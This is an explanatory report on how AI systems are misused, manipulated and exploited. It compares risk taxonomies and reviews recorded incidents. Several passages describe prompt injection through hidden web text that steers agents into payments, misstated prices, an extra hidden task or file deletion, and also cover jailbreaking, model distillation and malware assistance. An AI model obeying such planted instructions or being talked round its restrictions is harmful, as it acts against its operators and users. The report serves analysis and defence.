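# Misuse, manipulation and exploitation of AI systems, and how to prioritise mitigation

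## What does it mean to misuse, manipulate or exploit an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, imitate voices, make pictures and carry out whole tasks. Criminals want these abilities too, and the systems have themselves become worth attacking. Companies, governments and researchers therefore have to choose which harmful uses to guard against first, and how much inconvenience to impose on legitimate users. They also disagree about whether the main aim should be to reduce harm or to preserve and increase the benefits of AI. Because they use the same few terms in different senses, the terms need to be defined before the arguments can be compared.

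An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, content filters, or tools for browsing and paying.

### Three cases

Misuse of an AI system is the deliberate use of its capabilities to cause harm. For example, fraudsters use speech generators to copy the voice of a relative or senior colleague, then ring the victim and ask for money. Scams of this kind recur in the 191 cases that *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gathers from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In one, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call on which scammers had used AI to impersonate several of the worker's colleagues. The software worked as its makers intended, producing a convincing likeness that the scammers used for fraud.

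AI assistants that read web pages can also be manipulated by text hidden in those pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents (assistants that take actions for their users as well as answering questions) into making cryptocurrency payments. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, ran a harmless test with six instructions hidden in a made-up council page about bin collections. Four of them reached the model as ordinary text, because the software that extracts text from a page ignores how the page looks on a screen. A person would read that the annual subscription cost £52, but the model also received a request to tell the user it was free.

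Assistants sometimes act on such text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for worked answers. In one version of the quiz, both assistants also solved a sixth problem that human readers could not see.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, with no firm boundary between them. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. It is one form of manipulation, which means using crafted inputs or altered data to make an AI system act against the intent of its operator, whoever runs the system or has set it to work. Altered data includes text or pictures that someone has tampered with and that are used to train a model.

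In the last case, from February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities of its model Claude by asking it questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The technique, called distillation, involves training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models covertly and against its terms.

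Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so a second source is useful. In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It extended the accusation to six companies, while accepting that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. By October, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new countermeasures had cut the data the copiers obtained by around 90 to 99 percent.

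Copying of this sort is exploitation, which means using a weakness in an AI system to take data, the model, computing power or access. The weakness here is that a company selling answers to the public has to give answers, and it cannot easily tell when thousands of apparently separate customers are really one.

The three categories overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with a model to obtain its protected reasoning, the working it normally leaves out of its final answer. They did this without breaking any encryption or entering any database. Manipulation was their means of exploiting the system. Misuse can follow too, since Anthropic worries that companies release the copied models without comparable protections, and that other people could then use them to do damage in biology and cybersecurity.

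### The same words in other senses

None of this vocabulary is standard. Marchal and colleagues sort their cases into "exploitation" of a model's capabilities and "compromise" of the systems themselves. They would class the voice fraud as exploitation and an attack on the model as compromise.

Security specialists use "exploitation" to mean nearly the opposite. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a computer system to get in, disrupt it or extract information. Marchal and colleagues class nearly nine in ten of the cases they collected as "exploitation". A security engineer who saw only that figure would conclude that criminals mostly attack AI systems, but the study found that they mostly use them, and with little technical skill.

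In European law, the exploited weakness can be a person's rather than the AI system's. Article 5 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies where the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A plausible example would be a sales chatbot that pressed people with dementia into ruinous purchases.

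"Manipulation" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues define it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's full awareness or understanding, so the target is a person. Marchal and colleagues use the word in a single paper for manipulating prompts, human likeness and public opinion. The full phrase "manipulation of people" is clearer, and means influencing people by deception or by playing on their weaknesses. The scammers in the $25 million video call manipulated people, but they did not need to manipulate the AI system, which worked as designed.

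"Misuse" has a legal sense that differs from the everyday one. The EU AI Act, in the definitions the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that departs from the provider's intended purpose but could be expected from ordinary human behaviour. This doesn't require malice, so an office worker who asks a scheduling assistant about drug doses would probably qualify. Some plainly harmful use falls outside the definition because it is what the provider intended. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) mentions DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing from photographs, and someone who used it on a classmate's picture was using it as intended.

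### Does misuse need a harmful aim?

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Marchal and colleagues define it as the deliberate use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) to carry out or assist actions that may cause harm. Their definition also covers attacks on the AI systems themselves. Both definitions exclude accidents, however bad the consequences. For example, if a chatbot invents a court ruling and a lawyer relies on it without knowing it is fake, the chatbot has malfunctioned but nobody has misused it.

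One definition includes attacks on AI systems and the other does not mention them. A less obvious difference, over intent, matters more. Anderljung and Hazell require the user to be trying to cause harm, while Marchal and colleagues require only deliberate use that may result in harm. Someone who floods an online shop with machine-written guidebooks to earn a little money, without caring whether the advice is any good, easily meets Marchal and colleagues' definition but only arguably meets Anderljung and Hazell's.

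Neither wording requires the harm to happen, so a scam call is still misuse if the victim hangs up. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the law often punishes attempts, and that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder.

They also concede that what counts as harmful depends on values, and call misuse a "contentious and political concept". They therefore stick to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. This works for fraud, but much less well for state surveillance. They describe the US restrictions of October 2022 on chip exports to China as aimed at what the US government considers misuse. The Chinese government would presumably describe the same surveillance systems as policing. No definition will settle that dispute, and anyone who counts or ranks misuses has taken a side in it.

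Intent is also hard to observe. Marchal and colleagues admit that the motives in their data are educated guesses from press coverage. Google's security teams had the same problem when they searched a large archive of public web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that they found commands that would try to delete every file on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. The teams thought these unlikely to succeed, and judged that most of the authors were running experiments or playing pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the cases they classed as malicious rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Classifying cases by intent matters for finding criminals, but it matters much less to someone whose files have been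 deleted.

For this reason, European lawmakers seem to have partly stopped relying on intent in the EU AI Act. Article 5 covers manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate.

Manipulating a system requires only a conflict with what the operator wants, not a harmful aim. Howard's quiz is one example. Another is Nightshade, a tool that Marchal and colleagues describe. Artists use it to make invisible changes to their pictures to spoil any model that trains on them, and many people would side with the artists.

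### Two borderline cases

Political campaigns have begun to use AI-made material without disclosing it. Marchal and colleagues report that consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to fabricate favourable news stories for her campaign website. Staff of an Argentine presidential candidate circulated altered images of him as a soldier in battle. Other politicians used AI to clone their own voices and address constituents in languages they may not speak.

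Whether this is misuse depends partly on what counts as harm. The campaigns were trying to win votes rather than cause damage, such uses often break no rule of the AI service, and campaigns flattered their candidates long before AI. But voters are worse off if they cannot tell real coverage from manufactured coverage, and Marchal and colleagues add that public figures can now dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. The sheriff's news stories are worse than the politician's translated messages, because the stories told voters that something had been reported when it had not, while the translated voice may have conveyed nothing false except the impression that the politician spoke the language. If planting false beliefs in voters is itself a harm, the stories are misuse and the translated messages are at most a doubtful case. Someone who counts only injury or financial loss as harm would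 call neither misuse.

In the other case, a user asks a chatbot for a working hacking tool to see whether it can write one, gets the tool and leaves it in a folder. The user meant no harm, and nobody has been harmed. This is not misuse on the narrower definition, but it could be on the broader one, because the user acted deliberately and the tool may do damage later if the user publishes it or somebody steals it.

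Anderljung and Hazell describe a similar case from 2021, in which two researchers made a drug-discovery model seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it, to see what would happen. Running on an old laptop, the model listed over 40,000 toxic molecules within a few hours, some of them predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons.

It seems odd to call these people misusers, or to say that nothing concerning happened. The better word is "hazard", which Bengio and colleagues use for any event or activity that could cause harm. A company may have good reason to refuse the hacking tool without accusing the customer of anything. Using the tool on a stranger's network would be different, since unauthorised access can bring up to ten years in prison in the United States.

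### Harm, risk and dual use

Harm is damage to people or to what they depend on. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" illustrates the range, which includes death, injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a definition that the European Commission's text and Bengio and colleagues give in almost the same words. Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, added up over all the outcomes.

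Mitigation is anything that lowers the probability or severity of harm. A safeguard is a kind of mitigation, a measure in or around the AI system that prevents, detects or limits harmful use. For example, a speech company might have a safeguard against voice fraud that refuses to copy a voice without the speaker's consent. An employer might forbid staff to move money on the basis of a call alone, which is also mitigation but is not a safeguard, because it leaves the AI system untouched. The employer's rule also contributes to resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from the harmful uses that do occur.

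All of this is hard to prioritise because most capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. An attacker would ask that, but so would the person whose job is to protect the network, and the company that built the model usually lacks the context to tell them apart. Similarly, a single question from the distillation campaigns looked like ordinary work, and the campaigns were detectable only from the pattern across thousands of accounts.

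Ranking capabilities by how dangerous they are is therefore not enough to set priorities. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 people ask that question about a network and 20 of them are attackers. A filter stops 15 of the attackers but also blocks a tenth of the other 980 people, which produces 98 false positives (legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks). Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the balance between how much misuse a restriction prevents and how much legitimate use it prevents.

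These counts are not enough to judge whether the filter is worth having. Stopping 15 attacks would justify annoying many customers if the targets were hospitals, but probably not if the attacks would only have defaced hobby sites. Some of the 98 may have been the hospital's own security staff. The 15 attackers may also have switched to another model that does the same job, which is called substitution. If they could have done just as well with a search engine, the AI system gave them little uplift (the improvement in speed, cost or quality that AI brings to a harmful task) and added little marginal risk beyond what existing tools already made possible.

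## How do the main taxonomies classify these risks?

Deciding which harmful uses to guard against first requires a list of them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from them. The lists differ partly because their makers worry about different things and partly because they group risks by different principles.

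A voice-cloning scam, for example, is impersonation when classified by tactic and fraud when classified by the attacker's goal. It has no place in a taxonomy based on which part of the AI system was attacked, because nobody attacked the speech generator. The harm is financial loss, and the cause is a deliberate human act using a system already in use. All of these labels are correct, but they suggest different remedies.

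The early lists were based mostly on predictions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, appeared in February 2018, years before chatbots were in everyday use. Marchal and colleagues group it with studies that used hypothetical scenarios to map future risks. When they built their own taxonomy six years later, they could check it against reported cases.

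### By tactic

Marchal and colleagues took their starting categories from earlier literature. Two of them then read each media report separately and revised the categories as new patterns appeared. They ended up with ten tactics that use what a generative model can do:

| Tactic | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Impersonation | Poses as a real person and acts in that person's name |
| Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's likeness, for example in a photograph |
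| Sockpuppeting | Runs invented people, such as fake accounts that defend a government |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material using an adult's likeness |
| Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual material depicting children |
| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or pictures of events |
| Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission |
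| Counterfeit | Imitates a work, brand or style and passes it off as real |
| Scaling and amplification | Automates the production or spread of content |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors content to particular people |

The authors separated the tactics that depict people by asking whether the person is real, whether the depiction is static or interacts live, and what its maker does with it. A fake president who phones voters is impersonation, while a fake picture of a celebrity on holiday is appropriated likeness. The scheme sorts mainly by technique, but in places by harm. Sexual images could be made with several of the other tactics, but the authors list them separately because they are unusually damaging and because AI services generally forbid them whatever the user plans to do with them.

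The other group consists of tactics that compromise the AI system itself. The text describes nine of these, and the summary table and a later table of case counts both list nine, so the text's initial count of eight appears to be a mistake.

Six of the nine target the model: prompt injection, adversarial inputs (small input changes that cause model errors), jailbreaking (removing a model's restrictions), model diversion (using a model for something its developer did not intend), model extraction (obtaining a model's parameters or design) and steganography (hiding messages in a model's output). The other three target data. Poisoning alters the training data, privacy compromise reveals private information from it, and data exfiltration takes the training data itself.

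Most of these are manipulation or exploitation of a system, as defined earlier. Steganography is closer to misuse than to an attack on the model, because someone who hides a message in a generated picture is using the model to communicate in secret.

Marchal and colleagues also sort their cases by goal. They list 16 goals, including "unclear". Fraud and terrorism are hostile, profit and parody need not be, and research is benevolent. They call a goal combined with one or more tactics a strategy. Sextortion, for instance, combines the goal of fraud with the bulk production of intimate imagery. Strategies are probably more useful than tactics for choosing a mitigation. People use impersonation for both fake investment adverts and satire, so restricting the tactic alone would affect both.

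### By the attacker's objective and access

Security specialists start from what an attacker wants to do to the system. The US standards institute NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy in March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI. For generative systems they distinguish four objectives:

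- **Availability breakdown:** stopping other people from getting timely use of the system.
- **Integrity violation:** making the system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise:** obtaining restricted information, including the model's own parameters.
- **Misuse enablement:** getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

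The taxonomies then classify attacks by what the attacker controls, which may be some of the training data, the queries sent to the system, the documents and web pages it will read, or the model itself. They also distinguish attacks by the stage of development and by how much the attacker knows about the model.

Knowing what the attacker controls helps a defender decide where to put a barrier. For example, an attacker who hides text on a web page needs to control only that page. The attacker does not need an account with the AI company, so banning accounts would not stop the attack.

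The index deliberately lists prompt injection under all four objectives, because one technique can serve several purposes. Counting attacks by objective therefore requires first deciding what each attacker was trying to achieve.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy leaves out what people do with a system after getting past its restrictions. They argue that the techniques are often the same whatever the purpose. Tricking a chatbot into writing an insult and tricking it into helping with a weapon would both count as misuse enablement. This may be enough for an engineer who has to fix the weakness, but it is little help in deciding which of the two to prioritise.

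### By harm and by cause

Slattery and colleagues built their repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from existing classifications. They searched systematically, found 43 qualifying documents among 17,288 unique records, and later added 31 more that experts recommended. The team copied out the risks as originally described, and then needed categories for them.

They began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six broad areas. They coded as many risks as they could under it, then revised the categories to fit the rest. The risks that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems, security attacks, and problems of competition and governance. After several rounds, they had seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, that covered every relevant risk.

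Misuse has its own domain, "Malicious actors & misuse", with three subdomains: disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Attacks on AI systems fall under "Privacy & security", along with leaks of personal data.

A second taxonomy in the repository classifies the same risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether intentionally, and whether before or after deployment. Most misuse would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. Across the whole repository, the source documents attribute 42 percent of risks to AI systems and 38 percent to humans. These percentages are shares of the risks listed in those documents and don't measure how often the risks occur.

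The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) also groups risks first by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It then divides malicious use by activity, into criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops privacy, bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition included. Its chapter on risks has no heading for attacks on AI systems themselves.

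Manipulation of people is hard to place in this arrangement. Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use, but in the same pages they discuss companion apps that developers optimised for engagement and on which users became psychologically dependent. Such dependence can develop without anyone intending it. They acknowledge the overlap and refer readers to other chapters, which is sensible in a report but would not help someone who had to assign each incident to one category.

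*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) is written for organisations that need to put a price on their exposure. It has nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a model losing accuracy as the world changes), supply chain and threats to intellectual property. These contain 53 specific threats (the methods section gives 52, but the lists add up to 53). Each domain corresponds to one or more kinds of business loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational). A company can then estimate how often each threat will occur and what it will cost, and set money aside.

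### One fraud under four schemes

Suppose a thief steals the password of a woman who runs a small building firm and pays for an AI agent that can read her email, send messages and make calls. The thief gets past the agent's restrictions with a false story about overdue invoices. The agent then writes to 60 of her clients in her style and calls some of them using a copy of her voice. It asks them to pay into a new bank account, and nine of them do.

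| Scheme | Where the case goes | A mitigation this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Impersonation, scaling, personalisation and jailbreaking, with fraud as the goal | Require a speaker's consent before the agent copies a voice |
| Slattery and colleagues | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; human, intentional, after deployment | Have banks check first payments to new accounts |
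| Vassilev and colleagues | Misuse enablement, through control of queries | Make the agent harder to talk round |
| Huwyler | Misuse, with mainly legal and reputational loss | Insure against claims and set aside a reserve |

Someone who knew only the label might reasonably begin with these measures, though the schemes do not prescribe them. The measures would also burden different people. For example, bank checks would delay honest payments, while a consent rule would inconvenience people who clone voices for legitimate reasons.

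The two schemes also count the clients' losses differently. Slattery and colleagues' scheme treats the fraud itself as the harm, while Huwyler's counts the losses of an organisation using AI, so the nine clients' losses matter there mainly if the clients sue or complain.

None of the four labels covers the stolen password, although a second login step might have prevented the incident. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which password theft does not. If the agent had cooperated without being told a false story, their taxonomy would hardly cover the case.

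### Overlap and agreement between coders

Some overlap between categories is harmless, but it becomes a problem when people count. Marchal and colleagues define prompt injection as a form of adversarial input but list the two as separate tactics. Huwyler puts extraction attacks under "adversarial" and model extraction under "intellectual property". Huwyler's misuse domain also includes both deepfakes, which are a harmful use of AI systems, and prompt injection and jailbreaking, which are attacks on them.

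Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or misuse, but their coders had to choose the single most relevant domain. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities includes harm by malicious people using those capabilities, but it sits in the domain on AI system safety, so a reader who looked only in the misuse domain would miss it.

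Huwyler tested the nine domains on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and classified all of them. This is limited evidence for the taxonomy, because two domains, misuse (81 incidents) and unreliable outputs (36), hold 88 percent of the cases, and broad enough categories can fit almost anything. The paper has one author and reports no second coder. It also describes its data inconsistently. The methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025, with unreliable outputs and biases the most common, while the results section describes incidents from May to November 2025, with misuse by far the most common.

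A better test is whether two people, working separately, put the same case in the same category. Marchal and colleagues discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, but don't report how often they disagreed. In the MIT repository, one person coded each risk, consulting the team where needed. Slattery and colleagues report that two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 records, but this was when deciding which papers to include. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether independent users can apply the categories reliably.

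Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, provide some of the few real figures on agreement about harm labels. They used a language model to sort Reddit posts into categories of harm, and two researchers separately judged whether all, some or none of the labels on each of 60 posts were right. The researchers agreed on 72 percent of the posts. Their agreement was 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects more harshly when one answer dominates.

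These researchers only had to check labels a machine had proposed. Assigning labels from scratch is probably harder, so small differences between categories in any of these datasets deserve little weight.

### What Reddit users noticed

Rowe and colleagues also built their categories from the bottom up. They started with 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, excluding comments, and the model picked out about 575,000 that described harms from AI. It then extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks", merged duplicates, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

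Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 MIT subdomains and judged that it fully covers 13, partly covers eight and misses three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. For example, one subdomain is only partly covered because the taxonomy includes cyberattacks but does not mention the development of weapons.

Rowe and colleagues say the MIT taxonomy lacks several harms that users describe, including unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of people's data for training without consent, the burden of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. This somewhat overstates the gap, because their own comparison matches the gig-work category with MIT's subdomains on unequal performance and declining job quality, and the training-data category with the one on the devaluation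 of human effort. Both complaints therefore fit the MIT taxonomy, but under headings so broad that a reader might never learn of them. Grief over a discontinued companion is a better example of a missing harm.

The Reddit taxonomy's extra detail is useful for security. Its cybersecurity category has four parts, whereas MIT has one subdomain for attacks on AI systems. One of the four covers leaked keys and credentials, the closest any of these schemes comes to the stolen password in the invented fraud.

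The gaps in the Reddit categories are more worrying for anyone setting priorities. Some of the missing subjects did appear in posts, but too few to form a category, while 45 percent of posts were labelled "user frustration". A method that keeps whatever people mention most will tend to miss rare, catastrophic harms. It also reflects who uses Reddit, and the authors note that young, male, American and highly educated people are overrepresented there.

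### From a list to a priority

A taxonomy is useful for checking that no risks have been overlooked. Each of the 74 documents in the MIT repository covers, on average, only eight of the 24 subdomains, so a company relying on one document could easily miss some risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. But they say the repository does not record how likely or how severe each risk is, and ranking risks by expected harm requires both.

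Ranking categories by their number of incidents does not solve this, because the numbers depend on how the categories are defined. Suppose 100 incidents comprise 40 scams, 35 fake sexual images and 25 cyberattacks, so scams rank first. If the compiler splits scams into 20 voice scams and 20 email scams, fake sexual images rank first, although the incidents are the same.

Broad categories also make severity hard to score. MIT's fraud subdomain includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery, and its cyberattack subdomain includes biological weapons, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately. A single severity score for either subdomain would not describe any of its risks well, and the mitigations for those risks have little in common.

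In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that almost all taxonomies list risks and go no further. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, so they have an interest in making this criticism, but it seems fair. Their own taxonomy separates each risk from the mechanisms through which it appears, and attaches tests to those mechanisms.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the leakage of personal data as their worked example. A model may reveal something that a user typed in, or repeat something from its training data. For the first kind of leak, they took published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in none of the trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, in 51 percent with one example, and in 84 percent with three. They convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, where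 5 is the highest, and grade the system on the worst of them, which gives an E, the bottom grade. The average rate, 45 percent, would have obscured that the protection worked only when the prompt contained no examples.

The conversion rests on judgement. For data that a user typed in, the top severity starts at a 60 percent leak rate. For training data it starts at 30 percent, on the grounds that the people affected did not know they were exposed. These thresholds are published for the worked example, but most of the others are private, so outsiders cannot check how other risks would be graded. The severity measures only how often a safeguard fails under test. To estimate expected harm, someone would also need to know roughly how many people will try to extract the data and how much a leaked address would harm its owner.

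## What misuse has been recorded, and how far can the records be trusted?

Ranking misuses by expected harm requires some idea of how often each happens. The evidence comes from news reports, AI companies that investigate their own users, and the agencies and security firms that deal with attacks. These sources differ widely on which misuses are most common, largely because their information comes from different places.

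### The press record, 2023 to 2024

The 191 cases that Marchal and colleagues collected are now dated but still a useful baseline. The team used a monitoring tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, and added reports found by searching for word combinations such as "deepfake" and "victim". After removing duplicates, they recorded who was responsible and that person's apparent aim, where the report made this clear.

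| Apparent goal | Share | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 26.5% | A fake recording of a politician |
| Making money | 20.5% | Machine-written books and articles, produced in bulk |
| Fraud | 18.1% | An advert in which a fake celebrity recommends an investment |
| Research | 14.9% | A demonstration of a weakness in a model |
| Harassment | 6.4% | Fake nude pictures of a high-school pupil |

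These percentages are shares of the tactics recorded, although the paper describes them as shares of reported cases. One case can involve several tactics, and the table behind the percentages counts each of them, so a scam that combined a cloned voice with mass-produced messages would appear under fraud twice. The table has 249 entries for 191 cases. Opinion manipulation accounts for 66 of the entries, or 26.5 percent, but its share of cases could be higher or lower.

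Most of the cases needed little skill, because people used easily available tools to do what forgers and fraudsters had done long before AI. Apart from research demonstrations, Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems themselves: the artists' tool Nightshade and an uncensored chatbot.

Journalists prefer striking stories, and this affects the whole dataset. They reported a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon because it briefly unsettled the stock market, but they don't report a fraudster asking a chatbot to tidy up an email. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suspect that they missed covert uses such as disguising malicious code. Only three of their 249 entries are cyberattacks, which seems too low to reflect what criminals were doing with AI.

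### 832 banned accounts

Records from inside an AI company look different. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had asked Claude for help with writing malware. A similar share had asked for help with disguising malicious files or code, a use that the press would tend to miss. Only 54 of the 832 had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had already entered.

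The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how concerning the case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second six months.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to this rise. Their choice of accounts is another reason for caution. They picked the 832 from the accounts that Anthropic banned, because investigators knew enough about each user's activity to classify it. Suppose that investigators can classify 300 accounts in the first half of the year and rate 100 of them medium or higher. In the second half, they again find 100 such accounts but have enough detail on only 80 of the less serious ones. The share rated medium or higher rises from 33 to 56 percent, although the number of those accounts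 has not changed.

There is some evidence that attackers' behaviour did change. In the second half, users asked for less help with writing tools in advance and more help with searching and copying data from networks they had already entered. The typical account used Claude for 16 different techniques in both halves, so investigators do not seem to have just collected more detail on each user. But requests for help inside a network go with higher scores in the first place, so the shift in requests is weaker evidence than it looks. Some real increase seems likely, but the figures do not show how large it was.

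Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. This may well be true, but neither a rising share of risky accounts nor the total of 832 is evidence for it. The total depends on how many accounts investigators could describe in detail.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to shape opinion), surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of its models. These are some of the main cases:

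| Who | Aim | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian state espionage group | Intelligence on Ukraine, its allies and its drone suppliers | Targeted more than 20 organisations, and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Steal data and demand money for keeping it private | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 client organisations from another firm |
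| One French-speaking activist | Expose people linked to a political movement | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a site for looking people up by name |
| A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service | Monitor phone users without court orders | Built a system meant to cover about 25 million SIM cards, which the ban did not switch off |
| A China-based app studio | Sell chats on dating apps that it advertised as fully human | Over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
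| A French advertising agency | Produce political stories for paying clients | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little response from real readers |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Build guided rockets and missiles | Test-fired one rocket, apparently without success |

Most of the press cases from 2023 and 2024 were much less ambitious than these. Anthropic says that lone operators and small groups ran campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. That is the company's own judgement, and trials comparing people working with and without AI are a better test.

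The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, AI agents did nearly all the work. But Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the harm.

None of this shows which misuses are common. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report contains one fraud case, the dating apps, whereas fraud makes up 18 percent of the entries in the press study. Most fraud is neither novel nor notable, so a report that selects for novelty will leave it out, and the low count is not evidence that fraud has become rare.

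The misuse a company records also depends on its product. Claude does not generate images, so people who want fake sexual pictures use other tools. The absence of sexual imagery from the report's seven areas is therefore no indication of how much of it people make.

### Are all of these cases misuse?

The biological cases are the most doubtful. Anthropic describes five researchers or research groups whose work could support the development of biological weapons. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature or help somebody create one. The company withholds most identifying details and does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

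These cases may not be misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, which requires an intention to cause harm. Anthropic banned the accounts partly because the users had evaded its ban on access from certain countries. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

It is reasonable for a company to investigate such work, because a mistake about bird flu could do extreme harm. But a count of misuses that includes these five cases mixes suspicious circumstances and broken rules with attempts to do harm.

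### What happened after the user left the chatbot?

An AI company can see what its users ask for but often has to guess what they do with the answers. Anthropic learned of the apparent failure of the rocket test in Yemen because the users came back within hours to work out what went wrong. If the test had succeeded, the company might never have heard about it.

Some reported results are the criminals' own claims. The ShinyHunters affiliates said they could control electric car chargers in people's homes. A Turkish company that sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics had dashboards showing millions of views and likes for one official, but the numbers came from its own software and Anthropic could not verify them.

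The report is also unclear about whether anyone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. Its summary of trends says someone did. The case study says only that an operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver there, and that Anthropic cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

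The evidence on influence operations is better, because outsiders can look at what appears online. Anthropic rates eight of its nine influence operations on a six-step scale of reach, where the first step means that the content stayed within one community on one platform:

| Step on the scale | Number of operations |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three | 3 |
| Four | 1 |
| Five or six | 0 |

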